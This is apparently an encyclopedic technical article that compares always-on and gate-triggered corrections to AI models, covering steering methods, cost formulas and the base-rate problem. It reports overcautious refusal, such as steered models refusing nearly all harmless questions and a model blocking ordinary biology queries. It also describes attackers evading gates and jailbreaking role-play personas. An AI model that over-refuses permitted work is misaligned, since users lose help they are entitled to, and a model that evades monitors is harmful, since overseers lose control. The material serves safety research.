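# Context-conditional and always-on corrections to AI behavior

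## What a correction is and when it applies

A correction is any change that developers make to an AI model, or to the system around it, to alter one particular behavior. An always-on correction, which researchers also call global or unconditional, acts on every input the model receives. A gated or context-conditional correction acts only when the input, the output or the model's internal state triggers a detector, called the gate. Developers face this choice in activation steering, which shifts a model's internal numbers while it runs, and in model editing, which changes individual facts. They also face it in unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training data, and in the filters that companies place around their chatbots.

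A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot may have good reason to stop it from giving legal advice. StateScoop reported in March 2026 on a New York bill that would bar chatbots from giving legal or medical advice and let users sue the owners. The bill had reached the Senate Rules Committee by June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). Seven states, including Illinois and Nevada, already ban AI therapy chatbots, according to Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026).

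The company could make an always-on correction by retraining the model on examples in which it declines legal questions and refers people to a lawyer, then serving the retrained model to everybody. Someone who wants a pancake recipe also gets the retrained model, and nobody knows how the retraining affected recipes until somebody tests it. Crude always-on corrections do visible damage. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small model pushed toward refusal on every input would no longer name two countries that use the euro, but did name them when the same push was made conditional.

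Or the company could leave the model unchanged and train a classifier to score each message by how likely it is to ask for legal advice. If the score is above some threshold, the system sends a referral. Otherwise, the user gets the original model's answer. Whether the referral is sent in the right cases then depends on the classifier, which should flag "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" but not a request for a courtroom scene in a novel, even though the latter may contain more legal vocabulary.

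A correction's scope is the set of inputs on which it ought to change behavior. The term comes from model editing, where *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defined an edit's scope as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. The paper singled out "hard" out-of-scope inputs, which closely resemble in-scope ones. The courtroom scene is one such input. It is a false firing if the gate acts on that scene and a miss if it lets the landlord question through.

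### Where a correction can act

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something new from the numbers and combines it with what came in. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. The weights are numbers set during training that determine what every layer computes. They stay the same from one request to the next, whereas the hidden states are computed anew for each input. The model uses the output of the last layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

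Developers can intervene at any of these points. Many editing and unlearning methods change the weights. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a steering vector, a direction associated with some behavior, to the hidden states. The model continues with *s* + α*v* in place of the hidden state *s*, where *v* is the steering vector and α is a chosen strength. Experimenters usually compute *v* as the difference between the average hidden states on examples with and without the behavior. Filters act on the model's input or output text.

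### The gate as a number

Write *x* for the input and *g*(*x*) for a number between 0 and 1 that the gate produces. Both designs then fit on one line:

output = (1 − *g*(*x*)) × original behavior + *g*(*x*) × corrected behavior

If *g* is 1 for every input, the correction is always-on. A hard gate outputs only 0 or 1, while a soft gate can also output values in between.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula literally. For each token, it blends the original hidden state *s* with the steered one, and *g* comes from a probe, a small classifier that estimates how closely the hidden state resembles those from unwanted text. For a steering vector *v*, the blend (1 − *g*)*s* + *g*(*s* + α*v*) simplifies to *s* + *g*α*v*, so the soft gate scales the vector's strength. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) writes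 conditional steering in this shorter form and notes that fixing *g* at 1 gives ordinary steering.

A gate can blend numbers, such as hidden states or output probabilities, but it can't average two written replies, so a gate that chooses between finished answers has to be hard. The editor that Mitchell and colleagues built has a hard gate. A scope classifier scores the input, and a second model answers in place of the original when the score is at least 0.5.

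Some designs combine conditional and always-on correction. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers whether models that handle images and text abstain from answering, uses a soft gate with an optional floor. When the floor is zero, the steering switches off if the evidence is weak, while a higher floor keeps a small part of the correction active on every input.

Gates use different inputs. The legal-advice classifier above reads the prompt. Others read the output as the model generates it, or the model's hidden states, which takes little extra compute because the model has already produced them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares probes on the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4 with separate classifier models that read the exchange. The best probe was almost as hard for attackers to bypass as a classifier built on a full language model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

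They also differ in how much of the output one decision governs. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a coarse approach, in which short "safety summaries" carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. *Dr. No* computes its gate once per input, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compute theirs for every token. Fereidouni and colleagues decide separately for each neuron (a single number within a hidden state) and steer only those whose current value fits the unwanted concept better than the wanted one. A finer gate keeps one error from spoiling a whole reply, but its builders seldom have labels at that level of detail. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues had no labels showing which tokens made a text toxic, so they trained their probe on averages over whole texts and then applied it to each token.

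The gate normally runs all the time, but a correction still counts as gated if it acts only in some cases. For example, Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 models, but only flagged requests get different treatment.

### Self-limiting corrections

Some corrections are self-limiting, meaning that they run on every input without a detector but change little where the target concept is absent. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed steering vector with one computed from the hidden state *s*, so that *s* becomes *s* + λΔ*s*, where Δ is a matrix and λ a strength. The method constrains Δ to map hidden states from a sample of harmless prompts to almost zero, so the correction adds almost nothing on harmless prompts. Within that constraint, it fits Δ to map hidden states from malicious prompts to a direction that produces refusal.

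A second case corrects the model's output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) suppresses a concept by subtracting its contribution to the score of each possible next token, but only where that contribution is positive. Subtracting negative contributions too would raise the scores of tokens that the concept had been lowering. For a concept about academic and commercial publishing, doing so promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

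The label "always-on" is correct for such methods but not very informative, since the size of the change serves the same purpose as *g*. They can also fail in the same way as gates. The constraint in *AlphaSteer* covers the harmless hidden states used to build it, and others only to the extent that they are similar. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested *AlphaSteer* on harmless prompts that share either the structure or the key words of harmful ones. The share of these prompts that the model still answered fell from 98.6% to 94.2% on Qwen2.5-3B. On Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 97.1% to 73.8%, a drop equivalent to many false firings of a gate.

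Without a gate, the correction is also harder to interpret. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, Δ has nearly 17 million entries per layer. The probe of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues has 4,097 parameters per layer and returns one number for each token, which a developer can log and inspect.

### What each design costs

Whether a gate is worth having depends on six quantities. The last column gives values for a worked example, in arbitrary units of cost.

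| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | share of inputs in scope | 0.001 |
| *d* | cost of an always-on correction on one out-of-scope input | to be found |
| *f* | share of out-of-scope inputs on which the gate fires | 0.01 |
| *c* | cost of one false firing | 1 |
| *m* | share of in-scope inputs that the gate misses | 0.1 |
| *h* | harm of one miss | 50 |

Suppose the correction works wherever it acts. An always-on correction then leaves no harm in scope, and its whole cost falls on the other inputs: (1 − *p*)*d* per input on average. A gated correction costs (1 − *p*)*fc* for false firings plus *pmh* for misses. The gate is cheaper when

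*d* > *fc* + *mh* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

In the example, the gated design's expected harm is 0.00999 + 0.005, or about 0.015 per input, so the gate is better only if *d* exceeds about 0.015. If a false firing gives a user a referral to a lawyer instead of an answer, the always-on correction has to do at least 1/67 of that damage to the average ordinary request for the gate to be better. Light retraining might well do less damage than that, but the refusal vector that made a model lose its knowledge of the euro would do more.

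If 1,000 of a million requests are in scope, a gate that catches 90% of them and fires wrongly on 1% of the rest will fire correctly 900 times and wrongly 9,990 times. Only about one firing in twelve is right. This is the base-rate problem. When the target is rare, even a small error rate on everything else can produce more false firings than correct ones. OpenAI compares it to screening for a rare disease in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimates that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 0.05%, the gate in the example would be right about once in 23 firings.

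Test results can hide the problem, because on a test set with equal numbers of in-scope and out-of-scope inputs, the same gate would be right in 99% of its firings. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, therefore recomputes precision (the share of flags that are correct) for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) revisits a language-identification classifier that finds 9,900 of the 10,000 documents in a rare language. It wrongly accepts only 0.01% of other documents, but across 100 billion web documents that makes ten million false hits.

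A gate with low precision can still be better than an always-on correction. Its 9,990 false firings affect 1% of ordinary requests, while an always-on correction affects all 999,000. The choice depends on how *c* compares with *d*. They can differ because gated corrections are often blunt, such as a refusal, while always-on corrections have to be mild. If the gate switches on the same correction that would otherwise always be on, *c* equals *d*, and the break-even point in the example drops to about 0.005.

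The other quantities also affect the result. *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets thresholds so that its classifiers refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. With *f* at 0.001, the break-even *d* would be about 0.006 if *m* stayed the same, but a stricter threshold usually raises *m*. A larger scope weakens the case for the gate. At *p* = 0.1, the always-on correction could do more than half as much harm to an ordinary request as a false firing does and still be the better choice. *p* depends on how developers frame the rule. Lee and colleagues also give the reverse of the legal-advice rule, under which the model refuses whatever is *not* about legal advice, which would put nearly all of a general-purpose chatbot's traffic in scope.

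Few publications put prices on these errors. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) sets the cost of a missed error at $50 and a false alarm at $0.42 for a system that drafts customer-service replies. When 2% of replies contained errors, the cheapest monitor was a single detector with a high threshold. At 20%, it was cheaper to raise an alarm whenever either of two detectors fired. The paper acknowledges that the dollar figures are assumptions, but the cheapest choice changes with *p* as the formula predicts.

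Anthropic made the same kind of trade-off, without publishing figures, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic, so a very large *h* justified a very large *f*. Even "What is protein?" set off the filter, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic kept *c* down by passing blocked requests to a less capable model, so users still got an answer. It later retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology requests passed to that model by about 85%.

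### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the miss rate *m* as a property of the gate, but when people want the blocked behavior, *m* also depends on them. Anthropic notes that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. If disguise raised *m* from 0.1 to 0.5 in the example, the break-even *d* would rise from 0.015 to 0.035. The true effect could be worse, because the formula multiplies an average miss rate by an average harm. The people who work hardest at disguise may also be those who would do the most damage, in which case more of the misses would occur where *h* is highest.

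A monitor's false-positive rate can also change when its inputs change. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets several monitors to flag 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat. At the same thresholds, they flag between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat, another collection of real conversations. At 3.6%, the gate in the example would fire wrongly on about 36,000 requests in a million.

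Damage that nobody measures enters the sum as zero. Canesse and colleagues applied conditional steering to Llama 3.1 8B and checked it with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge commonly used to look for side effects. The score fell by 0.07 percentage points, but on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, the share the model answered fell by 26.3 points. Those prompts are deliberately close to the boundary, so 26.3% does not estimate *f* in ordinary traffic. Still, a developer who had run only MMLU would have concluded that the correction did no damage. The same problem affects *d*, perhaps more, since an always-on correction can do damage anywhere.

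The assumption that a correction works wherever it acts is also optimistic. Always-on corrections fail on some in-scope inputs, and the harm from those failures counts against them in the comparison.

### Four criteria

Few developers know all six quantities, so comparisons of the two designs rely on more qualitative criteria, each relevant to part of the formula.

Side effects are changes in behavior outside a correction's scope. They include changes that an always-on correction causes on ordinary inputs and changes that a gated correction causes when it is triggered by mistake. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) separates the size of side effects from their direction, since steering one behavior can strengthen or weaken another. Model-editing researchers measure the opposite, locality, which is how much behavior outside the scope stays the same.

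Evasion is a deliberate attempt to get the uncorrected behavior on an in-scope input. If a correction is gated, an attacker can look for inputs that don't trigger the gate, since the original model handles those. An always-on correction has no gate to avoid, though people can still search for prompts that override it. A correction can also fail without an attacker. Canesse and colleagues call it under-generalization when a correction blocks one harmful prompt but fails on close variants, such as a paraphrase or a translation, which an ordinary user might type by chance.

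Auditability is how easily someone can establish when a correction acted, how strongly, and what it changed. It has no symbol in the formula, but estimates of *f* and *m* depend on it. A gate can leave a record of each time it fires, but that record does not show when it should have fired and did not. A change to the weights leaves no such record in any single answer, so an auditor has to compare the model's behavior before and after the change.

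Generalization to new contexts is the degree to which a correction keeps working, and stays within its scope, on kinds of input its builders did not use. A conversation can be a new context simply because it is long. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training could degrade as a conversation went on. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned intent but respond less safely many messages later. After OpenAI trained ChatGPT to consider more of the surrounding conversation, safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm but by only 16% for harm to others.

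## Steering applied to every input

Always-on steering adds the same vector to a model's hidden states whatever the user has typed. Suppose developers find that a model flatters its users and want it to stop. They collect one set of examples with flattering replies and another with plain replies, run both through the model and record the hidden states at one layer. Then they average each set and subtract:

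*v* = average *s* over flattering examples − average *s* over plain examples

Researchers call this the difference of means. Anything the two sets share, such as language or subject matter, cancels out, leaving a direction from plain to flattering. Any other difference between the sets also remains, so if the flattering replies are longer, *v* will partly be a direction for length.

Sheng and colleagues build a refusal vector by recording the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, then subtracting the average for prompts the model answers from the average for prompts it refuses. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) instead averages hidden states over all the tokens of the model's response.

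The developers also have to choose a layer and a strength. Steering works much better at some layers than at others, and steering too strongly makes the text degenerate. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* picks a layer near the middle of the range where steering works, such as the 16th of 34 in the small open model Gemma-3-4B. It then finds the widest range of strengths at which the text does not degenerate.

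From then on, the system adds α*v* to every token's hidden state at that layer, in both the prompt and the reply, and the later layers compute from the shifted state. A negative α steers the model away from the behavior.

### An example in two dimensions

If hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096, two flattering examples might be at (4, 5) and (6, 3), which average (5, 4). Two plain examples at (1, 1) and (3, −1) average (2, 0). Subtracting the plain average from the flattering one gives (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives a steering vector of length 1, *v* = (0.6, 0.8). With α = −5, every hidden state moves by (−3, −4).

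Steering moves a gushing reply about a user's poem from (5, 4) to (2, 0), the average of the plain examples. It moves a pancake recipe from (4, −3) to (1, −7). The recipe had no flattery to remove, and its component along *v*, the dot product *s*·*v*, was 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0. Steering still moved it 5 units, as far as the gushing reply. Its component is now −5, well outside the range of the plain examples, which average 1.2.

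Moving two hidden states the same distance can do different amounts of damage. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) criticizes existing methods for treating shifts in all directions as equally harmful, and measures how far steering moves hidden states along directions other than the intended one. On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell as this unintended movement grew, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 across six benchmarks. So the 5 units might matter a lot for the recipe or hardly at all, depending on how later layers use that direction.

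Golden Gate Claude, the best-known demonstration of always-on steering, was meant to have side effects. Anthropic let the public chat with this version of Claude 3 Sonnet for about a day in May 2024. Its researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites hidden states as a few active features, and found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. They held that feature at a high value on every token. When users asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The feature is normally zero in text unrelated to the bridge, so holding it at a constant value adds almost the same vector everywhere.

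### Measured side effects

Strong steering can damage a model in more than one way. When Sheng and colleagues added a refusal vector to every input, Llama 3.1 8B resisted 100% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) across seven families of attack, up from 48%. But the share of harmless questions it answered on XSTest, a test for needless refusals, fell from 92.4% to 4%. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 71.6% of those questions, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 96% to 1%. Testing Qwen only for needless refusals would have missed most of the damage.

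More moderate steering has subtler effects, which Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, set out to measure. They tested five steering methods on three small open models, with 17 datasets that cover seven areas of behavior. In each experiment they steered toward one of three aims: answering harmful requests, hallucinating less or showing less bias. They then measured what happened to everything else. Their measure, which they call entanglement, is the root-mean-square change in score over all the datasets outside the target:

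entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

The entanglement measure squares changes in behavior, so it counts unintended improvements as well as losses. Reasoning was largely stable, with entanglement below 2%. Social behaviors, such as flattery and attempts to prolong the conversation, changed most, along with moral and political judgments. In the worst case, a social behavior degraded by 76%. Steering against hallucination made Gemma-2-2B more left-leaning and Llama 3.1 8B more right-leaning. These shifts would be hard to predict from the purpose of the steering or from its effect on the other model.

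By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any steering direction that changed the model's predictions too much on a set of ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement (side effects on other behaviors) rose sharply in most cases and often more than doubled. They also tried replacing the filter with a gate modeled on CAST, the conditional steering method of Lee and colleagues. For harmful requests, the gate kept the full effect of steering and reduced side effects to nearly the level seen with the filter. But when they steered Llama against one type of hallucination, the model became partly jailbroken and more biased even with the gate.

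*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measures these effects in more detail. It steers about 50 behaviors in each of three models, one at a time, and uses another model to score every reply on 67 behaviors from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the effects come from the particular directions rather than from disturbing the model in general.

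Steering tends to make replies more elaborate or more terse, whatever the developers wanted, and this pattern explains about 64% of the variation. But the effects are often asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, whereas steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

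This asymmetry undermines a common check, which compares the direction of a new steering vector with that of the vector for a behavior that should stay the same. The similarity of A to B equals the similarity of B to A, so it can't predict effects with opposite signs. The best similarity measure explained 23% of the variation in side effects.

Findings differ on whether a steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicts its effect on safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found, in six models, that steering made jailbreaks more successful and that the loss of safety correlated with the overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction. Removing the overlapping part consistently reduced the loss. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) also removes a single direction from the steering vector, but finds that direction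 by optimization. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, by contrast, found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal.

Both findings can be right. Overlap may be one cause of the damage, so removing it helps, but a vector with no overlap can still affect refusal after later layers transform it. The forecasting results fit this explanation. Predictions that accounted for how the shift travels through later layers gave the correct sign for 68% to 78% of the side effects they ranked as largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

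A correction can also appear to work for the wrong reason. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2025, compares the effects of steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypes in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned ones it mostly suppressed unrelated outputs, and aggregate scores hid the difference. The hypothesized explanation is that fine-tuning squeezes hidden states into fewer directions, so unrelated behaviors share them. The finding matters in practice because the models companies offer to the public are nearly always fine-tuned.

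### Removal, capping and null-space steering

Self-limiting corrections are meant to avoid these drawbacks by making the size of the shift depend on the hidden state. In the break-even formula, the goal is to keep *d* close to zero without the harm caused by false firings.

The simplest is directional ablation, which removes a hidden state's component along *v*:

*s* → *s* − (*s*·*v*)*v*, where *v* has length 1

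The state moves by exactly the size of its component along *v*, so a state with no such component does not move. Capping removes only the part of the component beyond a threshold. The table shows how far each correction moves four hidden states from the two-dimensional example. The last state represents a sincere letter of recommendation.

| Correction | Gushing reply (5, 4) | Plain reply (2, 0) | Pancake recipe (4, −3) | Letter of recommendation (6, 1) |
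|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 5*v* | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Remove the component along *v* | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Cap the component at 3 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

Removal doesn't change the recipe but moves the plain reply by 1.2, because plain replies have a nonzero component along *v*. The difference of means gives a direction but not the point along it that corresponds to "no flattery", so there is no reason to expect that point to be at zero. Affine concept editing, one of the methods that Siu and colleagues tested, therefore combines removal with a constant offset.

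In real models, removing a direction usually changes the wording of replies. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction at every layer to stop a behavior it calls derailing. In the two halves of the experiment, 14 and 18 replies stopped derailing, while 2 and 0 started. Removing a random direction had no such effect on the behavior, but it still altered the text of 42 and 44 out of 50 replies. A random direction should carry very little of any hidden state, but small shifts at every layer can be enough to change one token, after which the rest of the reply diverges.

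Steering sometimes does worse damage. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) artificially impairs models so that their output resembles the speech of people with disorders such as aphasia, and finds a direction for each of 54 impairments. Removing that direction after every layer changed the intact model's answers in all 54 cases, and in three of them the removal alone made the model give the aphasia-like answer.

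#### Capping along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues developed capping to keep chatbots in their usual role as a helpful assistant. They had three models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, such as a jester or an oracle, and answer the same questions as themselves. The average hidden state for the default assistant minus the average for the roles gives a direction that they call the Assistant Axis. The correction sets a floor, τ, on the component along this axis:

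*s* → *s* − *v* × min(*s*·*v* − τ, 0)

If the component is above τ, nothing changes. If it is below, the correction raises it to τ. The paper describes this as a form of conditional steering, and the threshold does act as a simple built-in gate. Unlike a hard gate, it causes no sudden jump, because a hidden state just below τ moves only slightly.

Capping several layers at once worked best, such as layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen3-32B. Harmful responses to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four benchmarks for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These jailbreaks worked between 65% and 89% of the time on the uncorrected models, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working.

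The floor often affects ordinary responses. Lu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of all their recorded responses, including role-play, which is about where the average default response lies. If default responses are spread evenly around their average, roughly half fall below the floor and get a small push. The benchmarks suggest these pushes do little harm.

#### Null-space steering

*AlphaSteer* shifts each hidden state *s* by a multiple of Δ*s*. Sheng and colleagues construct the matrix Δ in three steps:

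1. Collect the hidden states of many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix *H*, and find the directions perpendicular to all of them. These directions form the null space of *H*. The method obtains them as the eigenvectors of *HH*ᵀ whose eigenvalue is zero.
2. Build a matrix *P* that keeps only the part of a hidden state lying in the null space. For any harmless state in the collection, *Ps* = 0.
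3. Write Δ as *MP* and fit *M* by least squares, so that *MPs* comes as close as possible to the refusal vector when *s* comes from a malicious prompt.

The guarantee in the second step is exact only if a null space exists. In the two-dimensional example, the recipe at (4, −3) leaves one free direction, (0.6, 0.8), but adding the plain reply at (2, 0) leaves none. Large collections of real prompts cause the same problem in 4,096 dimensions. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero, so harmless states can move a little.

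The correction reduced measured usefulness only slightly. Llama 3.1 8B answered 91.2% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 92.4% before the correction, and its GSM8K score rose from 81% to 84%. Across three models and four tests of usefulness, no score fell by more than three points. However, the correction protected Llama less than adding the refusal vector everywhere, which achieved 100% resistance to jailbreaks. With the correction, Llama resisted 92% of jailbreaks on average, and only 63% of those that hide the request in a cipher. The choice of harmless prompts also matters, since the same method lowered the same model's score by 23 points on *PatchBench*'s harmless lookalikes.

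### Whether self-limiting corrections can replace a gate

Removal works poorly on the letter of recommendation in the table, which has a large component along *v* because sincere praise and flattery have a lot in common. It moves the letter by 4.4, nearly as much as blind subtraction does. The size of a self-limiting correction depends on how much of a direction is present, so the correction can only be as selective as the direction.

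Siu and colleagues did not design their experiments for this purpose, but the results allow a rough test. Two of their five methods remove a direction, and three add a vector. The table gives the range, across the three models, of effectiveness divided by entanglement. A higher ratio means more of the intended change per unit of side effects.

| Aim of the steering | Two methods that remove | Three methods that add |
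|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 4.5 to 9.4 | −0.7 to 0.9 |
| Less hallucination | −1.0 to 1.2 | −0.8 to 1.7 |
| Less bias | 2.0 to 6.8 | −0.4 to 8.7 |

Removal has a clear advantage only for harmful requests, where the aim is to switch off refusal. The methods also differ in how they find a direction and where they apply it, and those that add a vector already had weaker effects on refusal, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, if removal were inherently selective, it should also do better for hallucination. A plausible explanation is that refusal, unlike hallucination, has an unusually distinct direction.

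Some directions carry several kinds of information. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) asked models to rate sentences for morality and for grammar, and objects for price. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 and that of an equally correct sentence about funding clean water 9.29. The researchers then computed a direction for morality and subtracted twice the component along it, which flips the component's sign. Moral ratings became less accurate, as expected, but the correlation between price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change.

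This side effect was an improvement, because moral content had been distorting the other judgments, but it was still a large change in behavior that the correction did not target. Ordinary removal, without the doubling, did not reliably change even the moral ratings, so a self-limiting correction may also be too weak.

The Assistant Axis has a similar problem. Lu and colleagues found that models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the default assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers, so a floor on the axis pulls both back toward the assistant. Models also moved away from the assistant end when users asked for a particular literary voice or confided emotional distress. A novelist who wants a convincing villain may therefore get a weaker one. None of the four benchmarks tests creative writing.

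Null-space methods seem better placed, since they protect harmless hidden states explicitly. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, show why this can fail. They study steering inside attention, the step in which each token gathers information from earlier ones. The model computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can draw on, and the better a key matches the query, the more that token counts. Adding λ*r* to the query, where *r* is a steering vector and λ its strength, changes the score of token *j* by

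λ(*r*·*k*ⱼ)/√*d*ₖ

where *k*ⱼ is the token's key and *d*ₖ the length of the key. If every score changed by the same amount, the model would distribute its attention exactly as before. Steering of this kind therefore works only by redirecting attention, and a vector that left attention undisturbed on every input would do nothing at all.

Luo and colleagues tested whether a vector could leave attention unchanged on ordinary tasks and still steer elsewhere. They adapted the construction from *AlphaSteer*, removing from the steering vector the main directions in which keys vary on ordinary tasks. Removing directions that account for as little as 20% of the variation eliminated most of the steering effect. The directions needed for steering were largely the ones the model used on ordinary tasks.

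SKOP protects only the tokens that receive most of the attention. On ordinary tasks, fewer than 30 tokens out of about 250 receive 80% of it. SKOP removes only the parts of the steering vector that draw attention away from these tokens, and only in the 20% of attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention) most at risk. Ordinary steering lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score from 75.2% to 22.5%, with errors such as an answer that the price of a pizza was missing from a problem that stated it. With SKOP, the model scored 66.6%, and the steering kept more than 95% of its strength. The remaining loss of almost nine points on simple mathematics is still more than a gate would cause if it stayed off during mathematics.

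These results are consistent with those for *AlphaSteer*, which acts on whole hidden states and had an easier task. Malicious and harmless prompts produce hidden states that differ enough for a matrix to separate them. Luo and colleagues steered toward traits such as truthfulness and power-seeking, which a model can show in answer to almost any prompt. Like a gate, a null-space method needs some difference between the inputs it should change and those it should leave alone.

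Both also depend on calibration. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) compared the default state of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages with the floor that Lu and colleagues had set using English. Only the English default was above the floor. In the other 30 languages, the cap would shift the model's default state, and the shift would be largest in the languages with the least training data. A cap that does almost nothing in English would therefore be always on in Swahili. This might be beneficial, since steering toward the assistant end reduced harmful answers across nine languages, but Yoo and colleagues did not measure the cap's effect on ordinary answers.

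Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared steering with their soft gate directly against *AlphaSteer* on three models. The soft gate gave a better trade-off between steering effect and MMLU accuracy on all three, with the largest gap on Qwen2.5-7B. Because they were testing their own method, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

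## Steering applied only when a concept is detected

Conditional steering adds a steering vector to a model's hidden states only when a gate detects the relevant concept. The best-known method is Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), by Lee and colleagues, which uses two vectors. The behavior vector is an ordinary steering vector, which in their experiments makes the model refuse. The condition vector is a direction that distinguishes one class of prompts, such as harmful requests or legal questions, from the rest. The system compares the hidden state with the condition vector and adds the behavior vector only if the result falls on the specified side of a threshold.

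### How CAST tests a prompt

Both vectors come from contrasting examples. For the behavior vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and 100 of compliant answers, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. For the condition "harmful", a language model wrote 4,050 prompts, 90 in each of 45 categories of harm. The researchers matched each prompt with a random instruction from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. They then recorded the hidden states, subtracted the overall average and took the first principal component, the direction along which the states vary most. If the two sets differ mainly in the intended concept, this direction separates them.

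To test a prompt, the method projects the hidden state *s* onto the condition vector *w* and computes the cosine similarity between *s* and its projection. Since the projection lies along *w*, this works out as

similarity = |*s*·*w*| / (|*s*| |*w*|)

Suppose *w* is (1, 0). A hidden state of (3, 4) has length 5 and projects onto (3, 0), so its similarity is 0.6. A state of (1, 7) scores only 0.14, and a threshold of 0.4 would separate the two. But (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, because the formula ignores which way along *w* the state points. A high score therefore doesn't mean "more harmful", and developers have to find out from data whether the gate should fire above the threshold or below it. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the harm gate fires when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. That corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees, so the decision depends on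 small differences between states that are nearly perpendicular to the condition vector. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through the tanh function, which squeezes large values, to make the scores more predictable.)

A grid search tries combinations of layer, threshold and direction of comparison on the contrasting prompts and keeps the one with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of in-scope inputs that the gate catches). The search covers only the first half of the layers. The threshold has no standard range. Useful values were between 0 and 0.1 on the model Hermes 2 Pro, while the harm condition on Zephyr Beta worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. Lee and colleagues describe the method as highly sensitive to these settings.

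F1 also depends on how common the target is. The search uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so a company that copied the procedure would be tuning its gate for traffic that is half harmful. A gate that catches 90% of harmful prompts and fires on 1% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.94 on a balanced set. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the same gate has an F1 of 0.15, and a stricter threshold might do better.

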